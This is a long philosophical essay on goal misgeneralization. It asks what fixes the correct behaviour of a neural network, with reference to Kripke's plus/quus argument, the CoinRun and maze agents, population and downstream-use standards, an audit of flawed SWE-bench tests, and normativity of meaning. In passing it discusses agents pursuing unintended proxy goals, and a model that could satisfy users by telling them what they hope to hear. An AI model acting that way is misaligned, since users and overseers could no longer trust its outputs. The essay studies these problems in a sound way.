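This is good evidence that regret-based training makes better use of rare levels. As a standard, minimax regret does not depend on how common each level is, but somebody still has to specify which levels are possible and what the true goal is. For a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, somebody again has to decide which object earns the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in rare levels and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as unsettled there.

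### Which population?

A defender of the population standard could use the deployment population instead of the training one. If coins turn up anywhere in deployment, the CoinRun agent is wrong to run past them. But P is a joint distribution over inputs and outputs, and a team could know exactly how often its agent will meet a red line and a yellow gem without knowing which one the agent should choose. Researchers often assume covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs changes but the distribution of outputs for each input stays the same. The training labels then carry over to deployment for any input that had some probability in training, but the empty cells of the table have no training labels.

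The standard could instead be some natural population to which the training cases belong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of handwritten digits, where we can treat a large collection from many writers as a random sample of all handwritten digits. In their example of drug discovery, however, the tested compounds aren't a random sample of compounds in general, because testing is expensive and chemists test only the few they have selected for some reason.

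Any sample also fits many populations. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels. If one level in a million had the coin somewhere other than the end, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 did. The training levels therefore fit a population in which the coin is always at the end, one in which it is very occasionally elsewhere and the agent should get it, and one in which it is very occasionally elsewhere and the agent should ignore it.

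The best reply is that the sampling procedure determines the population, so nobody has to infer it from the sample. A pollster who draws names at random from the electoral register is sampling registered voters, whichever names come up. In CoinRun, the sampling procedure is the program that generated the training levels, and it always put the coin at the end. The population is therefore levels with the coin at the end, and the agent made no mistake on those. For many other datasets, the procedure can be described in several ways. Photographs from one website could be a sample of that site's photographs, of photographs on the internet, or of scenes a camera could record. Developers will choose among these descriptions by asking what they want the network to do.

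Sometimes a population determines which function is best, but nobody wants that function. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink did predict cancer in the training population, and the function with the lowest risk would use it. By that population's standard, a network that ignored the ink would be worse. But the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis, before any doctor has marked the lesion.

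### What the labels record

The outputs in P are often labels from people, in which case E[Y | X = x] is the average label that people give to x. This average describes what people will answer, not what they ought to answer, so on its own it fails Kripke's normativity condition.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept that some labels are "actually wrong", as when a person sorting emails marks a harmless one as spam. But the theory treats these mistakes like cases with no single right label, such as guessing someone's sex from a height of 1.80 metres. In both cases, it uses only the probability of each label.

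This leaves some room for mistaken labels. If 5% of annotators hit the wrong key on a piece of spam, "spam" is still the more probable label, so the Bayes classifier gives that label. But if a fraudulent message is so convincing that 60% of annotators pass it, the Bayes classifier passes it too, and a filter that catches it is wrong by this standard. A mistake that most annotators make becomes part of the standard, just as the man who regularly forgets to carry would be right if his dispositions fixed what he meant by "+".

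Labels also depend on what annotators think they are doing. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, and collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Twenty people said whether each item had the prohibited features, without seeing the rule. Another twenty saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Since an item breaks the rule if it has any of the features, the two methods should give the same verdicts.

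The answers of people who judged the features implied more violations than those of people who judged the rule. The share of annotators whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the items. Telling the first group about the setting did not remove the gap. The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels. Those trained on the first group's factual labels were worse at predicting judgments about the rule and tended to predict violations where people had found none. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels.

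Both groups saw the same pictures and texts, so the experiment gives two populations and two target functions. Balagopalan and colleagues think the correct label for a system that automates people's judgments is arguably the one from people who judged the rule. They leave open whether people ought to judge that way or to establish the facts first, and neither set of labels can settle that. Labels are still good evidence of correctness. If twenty people agree that a man in a suit meets the dress code, he almost certainly does. Their agreement is evidence because people are usually good at applying a dress code, but they could all be wrong about an unusual case.

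### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even with an agreed population and reliable labels, training can produce very different networks. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on new cases from the training population. In a 2020 experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All labelled about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

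Risk is an average, so networks with equal risk can make different mistakes even on ordinary photographs. A typical pair of the classifiers disagreed on 16% of them. This disagreement is compatible with the population standard, because f* still gives the right label for each photograph. The pixelated pictures are harder to judge by that standard. The researchers scored them against the original labels, sensibly assuming that a pixelated dog is still a dog, but a population of clear photographs does not imply this.

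One might reply that the data merely leave us ignorant of the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues' simulation of an epidemic is such a case. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days, so early data can't distinguish the two cases. But in the standard model they use, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. The simulation has a true β and D, and later infections will show which forecast was right.

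More data help when something besides the data already determines the right answer. But in the maze, no later observation will reveal whether the agent should have gone to the line, and someone who adds mazes that reward the line is deciding the answer rather than discovering it.

### Causes and invariants

Perhaps the standard should be the causal structure behind the data. Two features can be correlated in training even though only one causes the outcome, and the causal relation should persist when circumstances change. Researchers have tried to find such relations by looking for a rule that holds across data from several environments. Langosco and colleagues suggest this might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward.

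This works well in some cases. If the coin is at the end of some levels and elsewhere in others, "touching the coin earns the reward" is true in all of them, while "reaching the end earns the reward" is true only where the coin is at the end. Similarly, pictures from a hospital that doesn't mark lesions would show that ink is an unreliable sign of cancer. The rules about the coin and the ink then extend to new environments, including ones that had zero probability in training.

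But comparing environments only helps if they separate the features, and the maze's training environments never did. Varying the walls, starting points and object positions would leave "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" both correct in every maze. One can still ask what would have happened if the object had been red, but, as with selected effects, the answer depends on the reward code, including any mistakes in it. If people provide the labels, the mechanism that produces them is human judgment, so a fraudulent email that fools annotators in every office would be "not spam" in every environment.

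Not every task has a causal structure to find. D'Amour and colleagues point out that medical diagnosis requires causal structure, but the structure required in language tasks depends on the application. For example, a question-answering system needs knowledge of the world, while a translation system may do better to keep such knowledge separate from the meaning of the text.

### Finite use and new cases

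Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument directly to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They compare a model's training data, which records how people have used words, to the woman's past sums, which fit both plus and quus. They argue that a finite record of use does not justify extending a word to new cases in one way rather than another. Good results on a further test do not justify it either, because the test only adds more cases to a finite record.

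They consider several replies. One is that a model's training objective works like a disposition, since it assigns probabilities to words in contexts that nobody has written. They answer that the sceptic can ask what justifies assuming that new contexts follow the same distribution as the old ones. Another reply appeals to inductive biases, which might lead a model to the correct rule. They accept that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can in principle run any computable procedure, but deny that this gives them a general ability to follow rules. For the purposes of f*, one can add that a bias towards plus explains why a network adds without showing that it should. (They discuss shared practice as well, which is closer to the standard of downstream use.)

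Their most technical reply concerns learning in the limit, where a learner may revise its hypothesis as evidence grows but must eventually settle on the truth. Suppose the learner has to judge whether every number in an endless list is positive. It can start with "yes" and change to "no" if it meets a counterexample, so it reaches the truth after at most one revision. But this assumes that "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

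This argument against the population standard needs one qualification, because a population can be infinite. Suppose a population contains every pair of whole numbers, each pair (x, y) has probability 2^−(x + y + 2), and the output is always x + y. The pair 68 and 57 has probability 2^−127, which is not zero, so f*(68, 57) = 125. This population satisfies the extensionality condition for addition. But a second population could have the same probabilities and the outputs of quus, and the woman's past sums could have come from either. The population standard is therefore an answer to the sceptic only if something makes the first population the relevant one.

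Barman and colleagues also report experiments on addition. One small language model trained on numbers of up to 6 digits got 95% of such sums right, 16% with one or two more digits, and none with three or four more. Another, trained on up to 20 digits, fell from 76% within that range to 0% just beyond it. When the researchers gave this model extra information about the position of each digit, it scored 92% within the training range, 73% just beyond it and 34% further out. They conclude that this added bias accounted for most of the model's success on longer numbers.

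Kripke's plus and quus problem implies nothing about a model's accuracy, though the researchers describe the collapse as what it predicts. The sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly at every length tested. The experiments are better evidence about what small models learn, and their standard of correctness does not come from the training distribution. Sums with 7-digit numbers had zero probability in the first model's training distribution, yet the researchers could mark its answers wrong because they had already chosen addition as the rule.

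## Downstream use as the standard

Someone who asks a language model to add two 7-digit numbers can call its answer wrong without knowing whether its training data contained any such sums. She only has to know what she asked for. So the standard of correctness may come from the people who use a network rather than from the people and data that shaped it.

Downstream use is a particularly good standard for general-purpose language models, because their designers foresaw few of the things people do with them. The designers probably never thought about turning a knitting pattern into a table. But a knitter who asks for one can see that the model has left out a row, and she doesn't need to know what the designers intended.

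However, "use" could mean what the present user wants, a plan of use that people recognize, or a community's practice of correcting outputs. These can conflict. A student may want a tutoring program to write his essay, while the recognized plan is for it to give hints, and teachers may object even to some of the hints.

### What the present user wants

A user's purpose usually covers the specific case being judged, and the user is available to explain it. If a woman asks a model to total her receipts, the right output is their total. An output can also be wrong by this standard, as long as we don't confuse her purpose with her reaction. Suppose the model answers 412 when the total is 421, and she accepts it. The answer is still wrong, because she wanted the total. If her satisfaction were the standard, the model could meet it by telling her whatever she hoped to hear.

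Designers may even want users to decide, and can write a specification that tells the model to follow users' instructions. The designers then determine whose purpose counts, and the user supplies its content. But designers usually limit this authority. If a man asks for a message that will trick pensioners out of their savings, his purpose is clear, and a refusal is an error when judged by that purpose. A target function for fraud is coherent, but few people would conclude that the model should have written the message.

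Users also want different things. Suppose two companies buy copies of the maze agent, one to collect lines and the other to collect yellow objects. When both copies go to the gem, one misgeneralizes and the other doesn't, because the right output now depends on the user u as well as the input x:

right output = f*(x, u)

A model may receive an input without any information about how its output will be used. For example, a tenant and a lawyer could submit the same lease and ask for a summary in the same words, the tenant to find out what she will owe and the lawyer to find unusual clauses. A short summary that suits one of them may not suit the other. If it doesn't, the model lacked information about the user, and its failure is not evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

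The user's purpose is often more specific than the designers' intention, but otherwise it has the same weaknesses. It can leave cases open, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what determines its content.

### Plans of use

The philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes connect an artefact's function to a use plan, roughly a series of actions for reaching a goal using the artefact. *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts* (Buda and Primiero, 2023) sets out Vermaas and Houkes's definition. To ascribe a capacity to an artefact as its function, a person must believe that the artefact has this capacity when someone carries out the plan, and that the capacity helps to explain the plan's success. She must be able to justify both beliefs. The plan's developers must also have chosen the artefact for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

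The best argument for this version is that it distinguishes a faulty artefact from one that somebody used badly. The plan for a transcription model might tell users to record in a quiet room. If a journalist records beside a motorway and gets nonsense, she has not followed the plan. And if only one user thought of using the model to turn interviews into poems, he can't call it faulty for failing to do so.

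Plans can also begin with users. In an example from Buda and Primiero, someone resizes and colours the cells of a spreadsheet to make pictures. She shares the idea, and others take it up. A graphic designer makes templates, a programmer writes macros, and eventually the manufacturer adds picture-making to the next version. The original designers intended none of this. Similarly, people could discover a use for a language model, teach it to one another and come to rely on it before the company knew about it.

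A plan for using a behaviour can change whether it counts as a malfunction, even if the behaviour stays the same. Buda and Primiero repeat a story that Google's first mail servers took more than five seconds to send a message, and that the delay looked like a malfunction until the company offered it to users as time to change their minds.

The maze raises a problem for the definition. A company that has watched its agent reach yellow lines in thousands of mazes can justify believing that the agent can reach lines. This belief may be false in mazes with red lines, so the definition allows for error. But once the company learns that the agent prefers gems, it can no longer justify the belief or, strictly speaking, ascribe the function of reaching lines to the agent. A failure would therefore stop being a malfunction as soon as everyone knew about it. The company would surely still say that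 it had the wrong agent. It could appeal to the plan it had when it bought the agent, but then the standard would be an earlier purpose rather than current use.

### Users at several levels

Buda and Primiero's own theory gives use a larger role. They start from a standard picture of computing as a series of levels, running from intention to specification, algorithm, program, machine code and finally the running machine. Each level is correct if it carries out the one above, so the standard ultimately comes from the intention.

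They add a second structure, made up of levels of users. End users are one level, and programmers, interface designers, publishers, owners and policy makers are others. Systems that learn from data also have annotators and labellers. (Some "users" are machines, such as the compiler that translates a program into machine code.) Users at each level have their own requirements, which may compete with the logical specification. For instance, an application that gathers messages from every messaging service is technically feasible, but firms have closed the interfaces it would need. A reviewer at an app store can reject a program that does exactly what its specification requires. If a phone's owner has installed unauthorized software, it is unclear whether the original specification or the new one determines correct functioning.

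On this theory, an artefact is pragmatically correct if and only if all the ways people at the different levels use it, and ask to use it, converge. If some users depart from the intended use in a way the specification does not explicitly exclude, the new use extends the specification and becomes correct. Making pictures in a spreadsheet is therefore a correct use, but breaking into a database by typing commands into a web form is incorrect because it contradicts explicit requirements. It would become correct only if someone changed those requirements.

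This describes general-purpose models well, since their specifications leave most uses open. But the definition requires convergence, and the two companies that bought the maze agent want it to reach different objects. If both requests count, the agent is not pragmatically correct whichever object it reaches. That verdict reflects the conflict but doesn't identify a target function. The rule about deviant uses, by contrast, is too permissive, because a specification can fail to exclude a use that its writers would have rejected if they had thought of it. Buda and Primiero acknowledge that their approach risks counting malfunctions as correct.

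### Kripke's sceptical solution

The remaining version appeals to a community's practice instead of individual purposes and plans, and its best-known defence is Kripke's, developed on Wittgenstein's behalf. Kripke offers a sceptical solution, which he compares to David Hume's treatment of causation. A straight response to the sceptic would find a fact that makes it true that someone means plus. Kripke concedes that there is no such fact about an individual speaker, but he holds that people can still say that Jones means addition by "+", provided that there are conditions under which they may assert it and that asserting it is useful.

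According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a community may assert that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his wrong answers are not often bizarre. If he answers 115 to 68 + 57 because he forgot to carry, they can still say that he means addition, since he seems to follow their procedure, but they can't if he often gives answers like 5. The assertion is useful because people rely on one another's answers, as when a customer who wants five apples needs the grocer to count as she does.

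This doesn't define the sum of two numbers as whatever most people would say. It concerns when people may treat someone as an adder. A parallel account of goal misgeneralization would stop looking for a fact that makes one function f*, and would ask when people may assert "this model misgeneralized". They may do so, roughly, if:

1. in familiar cases, the model's outputs agree with the ones its users accept, so that they treat it as performing a certain task;
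2. in new cases, it stays competent, but its outputs depart from what users accept after their usual checks, and do so in a way that fits some other task;
3. the users largely agree about these corrections.

The claim is useful here too, because people learn not to rely on the model in the new kind of case and its developers learn of a problem to fix.

Kripke's contrast between slips and bizarre answers resembles the contrast between capability failure and goal misgeneralization. A CoinRun agent that heads for the coin but dies on the way is like Jones when he forgets to carry. An agent that skilfully runs past the coin is more like a man who answers 5, because observers stop saying that it was pursuing the coin.

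The account also explains the difference between the two experiments. Almost everyone would correct the CoinRun agent, so they may say that it misgeneralized. There is no agreed correction in the maze experiment, which fits the researchers' conditional verdict.

However, the conditions for asserting something are themselves rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that several philosophers have raised on this basis. The sceptic can ask what makes "assert this when the answers agree" the rule that people follow, rather than a rule that matches it until some future date and then differs. If no fact settles which rule governs an expression, then no fact settles which conditions govern "Jones means addition". The solution therefore seems to need the kind of facts it denies.

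Someone interested in networks can escape this by keeping the assertion conditions but no longer denying that there are facts about meaning. The account then assumes that people's corrections have meaning, just as the intention view assumes that designers' thoughts have content. It no longer answers the sceptic, but it may still be right about when people can call a model's behaviour wrong.

### Learning and extending a practice

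Correcting an output involves more than disliking it. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A captioning system that produces "tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm. A speaker who participates in the norm can also cite it as her reason for saying "tiger", ask others for their reasons, and dispute whether the norm applies or whether anyone should accept it. Such exchanges are frequent; Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which people tried to repair a problem in conversation about once every 1.4 minutes.

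This makes the practice version more plausible than a simple count of users' reactions. Users who reject an output can explain why, and someone else can change their minds. Schlangen also thinks it unlikely that a dataset could contain the only correct set of norms, outside a few fields with authoritative classifications. (He argues that AI systems merely conform. Today's chatbots can at least produce reasons for their word choices, but a network doesn't have to participate in a practice for people to judge it by one.)

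Some philosophers have drawn advice for AI developers from Wittgenstein's later work. They argue that a rule doesn't determine how to follow it, and that people mostly follow rules alike because they share training, social groups and a culture. Developers therefore can't prevent every misunderstanding by adding exceptions to an instruction or listing everything else that matters, since people will read the additions differently too. These philosophers recommend showing a system how people from varied backgrounds carry out instructions in many contexts, or having such people judge whether the system's own attempts are satisfactory, without giving explanations that would also need interpreting. They also suggest building different systems for different groups of users.

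These are sensible ways to convey a practice, and giving bare verdicts resembles RLHF. But the same philosophers concede that none of these methods settles what a rule requires in a situation nobody anticipated. In one of their examples, a chess player with a minute to move knocks over some pieces, and the rules don't cover whether the time she spends replacing them counts. Officials can make a ruling, and people with similar training may well agree on it. Until there is a ruling, the philosophers think, there is no standard by which anyone could misapply the rule.

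Claims of goal misgeneralization are often about cases that users' existing practice doesn't cover. Users may all find it natural to extend the practice the same way, as they would for a moved coin. If they don't, the practice doesn't determine what is correct for the gem until somebody extends it.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A more familiar objection is that communities can be wrong. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, repeats Kripke's point that a person's dispositions can include mistakes, and the same is true of a group's. Suppose all the users of a language model believe that astronauts on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and they correct the model whenever it denies this. If their corrections set the standard, the model's denial is an error even though it is true.

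One reply is that large groups are reliable. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The calculation also requires independence, which people who picked up the same myth don't have. And it assumes that there is already a right answer, so it can't show that the majority's agreement makes an answer right.

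A better reply is that a practice includes ways of checking. The users could ask astronauts, or calculate how small the Wall would look from the Moon, and by their own judgment they would then withdraw the correction. On this view, the standard is what the practice would approve after all its checks. But we still need to know why the later verdict is better. If it is better only because it is later, then a community that forgot its astronomy and returned to the myth would be right again. If it is better because the checks reveal what is visible from the Moon, then the facts about visibility make the answer right, and the practice is how people find them out.

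How people use the word "visible" still determines that the question is about the naked eye and not a telescope, but the answer then depends on the size of the Wall, its distance and the limits of human eyesight. Similarly, a community's use of "+" may well make it a sign for addition, but it doesn't make 125 the sum of 68 and 57.

### Conflicting uses and later uses

Communities also contain conflicting practices. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held, in Nix v. Hedden, that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists count them as fruit. Schlangen describes the case as a decision between a norm that fits biology and one that fits everyday usage. An image classifier that labels a tomato "fruit" would be right for a botanist and wrong for a customs officer. Specifying the use resolves many such conflicts, but when a single output has to serve both uses, a court or something like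 one has to give one use priority.

A new use need not make old outputs wrong, because it can add a target function for comparison while leaving earlier comparisons unchanged. Suppose developers train a maze agent in 2026, and in 2028 a warehouse adopts it to follow floor markings of any colour. When the agent went to gems in 2026, it departed from the warehouse's function, but nobody had adopted that function yet, so it would be odd to conclude that the agent had been making mistakes. Similarly, a bridge for horse-drawn carriages was not defective in 1800 just because lorries would one day be too heavy for it.

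George Wilson, one of Kripke's interpreters, holds that what people mean by an expression is settled only over time. On a similar view of networks, the warehouse would complete a standard that was unfinished in 2026, and its verdict could apply retroactively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that Wilson's position may collapse into subjectivism and that it still faces the sceptic's challenge. It also seems unnecessary here, because we can say that the agent was neither right nor wrong by the practice of 2026 and is wrong by the practice of 2028.

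The definition of goal misgeneralization requires the training feedback to have been correct, which limits the later uses by which an agent can be judged to have misgeneralized. Someone who wanted an agent that avoids yellow lines would have to regard every reward in training as a mistake, so for her the agent is unsuitable but has not misgeneralized. The agent can be said to misgeneralize in the warehouse because its use there agrees with all the feedback it received.

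### An audit of a benchmark

Programmers recently had to decide whether to trust their own judgment or a fixed benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. AI companies have used its 500 programming problems to measure their models' progress. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the old code, and has to change the code so that it passes every test without seeing the tests, some of which the old code already passed. As Barman and colleagues remark of benchmarks in general, SWE-bench Verified is a frozen record of earlier judgments.

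OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

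In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool take account of the type labels in a program. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the developers' original change fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

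A pass could be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the information in training, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI has an obvious interest in faulting tests that its models fail, but it published its examples, so anyone can check that the function's name is missing from the description.

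The engineers thus overruled the score, which is strong evidence against treating a fixed set of tests as f*. It also shows how much people rely on a practice of review when they judge a program, but it is weaker evidence that the practice is itself the standard. Three experts had independently reviewed each of these problems in 2024 before OpenAI included it. If experts' verdicts made tests correct, the tests would have been correct in 2024 and faulty by 2026, although nobody had changed them. OpenAI explains that flaws remained despite the earlier review. The later engineers also based their reasons on the description and the code, not on what engineers tend to approve.

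A defender of practice can answer that those reasons only count as reasons within a practice. The name of a function matters a lot if other people's programs call it by that name. Programmers' shared understanding of such requests, rather than anything about the computer, determines that the name was unimportant in this problem. This seems right, and like the example of the Great Wall, it supports the view that the practice settles what the task is, including which details matter, while whether a piece of code performs the task depends on what the code does when someone runs it.

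OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in a similar way. Such audits would have little point unless engineers' latest verdict on whether a solution does what somebody asked for could be wrong, and they could find out by looking again.

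## Whether "mis" needs an "ought", and whom it would bind

When engineers found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on the benchmark. It could have accepted the finding and kept using the benchmark anyway. Similarly, "the agent misgeneralized" may only classify what the agent did, or it may also imply that somebody ought to have acted differently. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the correctness conditions of words imply obligations, and most of their arguments also apply to neural networks.

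### From correctness to obligation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls the best-known argument for obligations the simple argument, and cites Boghossian's 1989 paper as its classic statement. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Therefore, a speaker who means green by "green" ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green. If the argument works, every standard of correctness meets Kripke's normativity condition. It would then follow that a network with the target function f* ought to output f*(x) simply because f*(x) is the correct output for x.

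The conclusion is too strong, because nobody can apply "green" to every green thing, and most philosophers think that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. Whiting first weakened it, so that a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this no longer forbids anything. If a thing is red, the speaker has no obligation to call it green, but she might still be permitted to. Whiting then replaced "ought" with "may", so that she may call a thing green if and only if it is green.

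Others keep the "ought" but apply it to the whole conditional, so that the speaker ought either to apply "green" to green things or not to mean green by it. A similar requirement for networks would give developers two ways to comply. A team that wanted an agent to go to lines but got one that goes to gems could retrain it or adopt yellow objects as the target instead. The requirement would be met either way, so it does not imply that the agent itself should have acted differently.

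### Correctness as sorting

Anti-normativists, among them Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss, Hattiangadi and Jerry Fodor, accept the premise of the simple argument but deny that any "ought" follows from it. On their view, "correct" only sorts uses of a word into two kinds, such as true and false. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, imagines someone who tells a trusting grandmother that 57 + 68 is 325 to cheat her. The answer is incorrect, and the trick works only if the cheat means plus by "+". If the cheat ought to have answered 125, that is because cheating her is wrong.

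Verheggen also quotes an example from Glüer and Wikforss, in which people can sort things into tables and non-tables. If there were a norm that everyone ought to kick tables, people would be obliged to kick anything that was a table, but the obligation would come from the norm. Hattiangadi makes a similar point about the weather, which Liebesman discusses in *The Normativity of Meaning*. Rain gives a woman a reason to carry an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but a theory of rain need not explain that reason.

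Whiting answers that "correct" is a normative word and does not change its meaning when people apply it to language. Suppose that Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and that she correctly applied "red" to a red object. It seems to follow that she behaved correctly twice, which suggests that "correctly" has one sense in both cases. Liebesman considers a reply on which correctness is a general property with more specific kinds, only some of them normative. When old-fashioned grammarians call it incorrect to end a sentence with a preposition, for instance, they may only be expressing their own standard. The inference about Sophie would then be valid, but it wouldn't show that she ought to have called the object red. (Whiting denies that the grammarians' claim is true in any sense.)

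Normativists and anti-normativists also agree on which uses of a word such as "green" are correct and which are incorrect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the normativist therefore has to explain why a theory of meaning needs the normative notion, and it will not be enough to say that the word "correct" sounds normative.

Allan Gibbard offers such an explanation. He argues that one ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white, and that this follows from what "nothing" means. His "ought" is an ideal one that ignores the consequences of holding a belief, so it applies even if a demon will blow up the world unless you believe both. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian replies that the norm comes from the nature of belief. A false belief is defective, but people can also hope or desire that something is so, and different norms,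 if any, apply to those attitudes. If Boghossian is right, Gibbard's argument applies to networks only if they have beliefs, and a maze agent can go to the gem without believing anything.

Kaplan (2020) takes a middle position in *The problem with descriptive correctness*. He argues that most anti-normativist arguments share a problematic feature, but he doesn't conclude that correctness implies obligation. In his view, correctness isn't descriptive, though it may not be fully normative either. One critic has replied that Kaplan concentrates on theories that explain meaning by dispositions, so correctness could still rest on other descriptive facts. This reply is fair, since Millikan's theory, for example, appeals to history and could be true even if every dispositional theory is false.

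Kaplan's position is more plausible about whether a network differs from a given function, which is a descriptive matter, than about whether that function is f*, which is harder to classify.

### What follows if there is no "ought"

On the anti-normativist reading, "misgeneralized" means that the network differs from f* on the new inputs while still acting competently, as the definition requires. Any "ought" comes from what people want or from some independent norm.

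This reading gives sensible results when the target function is a bad one. Suppose a gang trains a network to write fraudulent messages, but the network writes accurate financial advice when given a new group of recipients. The gang has a reason to retrain it, given the gang's aims, but a police officer could agree that the network had misgeneralized and be glad that it had.

Verheggen thinks that anti-normativists concede too little. She agrees that what a speaker ought to say depends on her goals, but argues that facts about meaning always affect what someone who wants to say something meaningful ought to say, while facts about the weather may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the cases may not differ, since a speaker may not care whether what she says is correct.

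Whether the link to somebody's goals is essential for networks depends on the standard. Every departure from f* matters to somebody if f* is defined as what the designers want, but a departure may matter to nobody if f* is the best function for a population. For example, a network that diagnosed skin lesions without using the surgical ink would differ from the best function for its training population, and no doctor would want it corrected.

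### The triviality objection

If "misgeneralized" only means "differs from f*", an opponent can object that every network differs from countless functions and perfectly matches the one it computes. For ten test mazes, each with a red line and a yellow gem, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions that choose one of the two objects in each maze. The agent's choices match one of these functions and differ from the other 1,023, and all of them are compatible with what the agent did in training. Unless something picks out f*, we can say either that the agent misgeneralized or that it generalized perfectly, since each claim is true relative to some function.

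Most of the 1,024 functions are arbitrary lists that nobody would call a goal. Excluding them does not remove the problem, because "go to the line" and "go to the yellow object" both remain. CoinRun has the same problem. An agent that trained on the original levels and then fetched every coin that the researchers moved would be competent, and its behaviour would fit the goal of getting coins, but it would have misgeneralized relative to the goal of reaching the end of the level. This sounds absurd only because everyone assumes that the coin was the point of the game.

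An anti-normativist can answer by making the claim explicitly relative. "Misgeneralized" is incomplete until someone supplies a function, just as "to the left" is incomplete until someone supplies a point of view. Langosco and colleagues supply a function in their conditional verdict on the maze. A claim of this form is not trivial, since it can be false, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone ought to do anything.

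However, the speaker has to succeed in supplying a function. If she says "relative to the function that sends the agent to lines", Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes her words stand for that function and not for some quus-like variant of it. The extensionality condition therefore still applies, because even someone who gives up the idea that correct outputs ought to occur needs something to fix which outputs are correct.

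The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of the problem. A theory that explains meaning needs to identify the facts on which meaning depends and a principle that connects those facts to meanings. Suppose a plausible principle assigns addition to "plus" from a speaker's dispositions. The sceptic can propose another that assigns quaddition from the same dispositions, and the dispositions do not show which principle is right.

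The candidates for f* need such a principle too. Given the same facts about the maze team, one principle leads to the function for lines because the team used the word "line", and another leads to the function for yellow objects because the team would have paid for those, so someone still has to say why one principle is right.

The error constraint is also just as strong without the "ought". A theory of addition is bad if it implies that the man who forgets to carry never makes a mistake, whether or not he is obliged to avoid mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers separate the two problems in this way. So if anti-normativism is right, a standard need not meet the normativity condition, but it must still meet Kripke's other demands.

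### Standards that people adopt

In his later work, Boghossian gives "mis" a little more content than the anti-normativists do. He says he never meant his 1989 argument to establish an obligation that holds whatever a speaker wants, and he now agrees with his critics that correctness doesn't imply one. A speaker who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead an audience ought to say something incorrect. But Boghossian still calls correctness normative, because to call something correct is to evaluate it by a standard.

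He describes a structure that words share with music, dances, games and even folding a folding bicycle. People adopt a standard for doing something, and what they do is then correct or incorrect by that standard, even if reason did not require them to adopt it. A pianist has no obligation to play the "Moonlight" Sonata, but if she is playing it, some of the notes she might hit are wrong.

A team that adopts "collect lines" as the specification for its agent does the same. This explains why the verdict on the agent sounds like a criticism and not just a comparison of two functions. The explanation doesn't require the view that meaning creates duties.

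Boghossian also notes that a belief can be incorrect even though the person ought to have formed it, given misleading evidence. For example, a detective may reasonably suspect the wrong man because somebody planted his fingerprints. The training levels in CoinRun were similarly misleading, because running to the end was as successful in them as getting the coin. We can therefore call the agent's later behaviour incorrect without calling the algorithm's generalization from its data unreasonable. This suits goal misgeneralization particularly well, since correct feedback can still lead an agent to learn the wrong goal.

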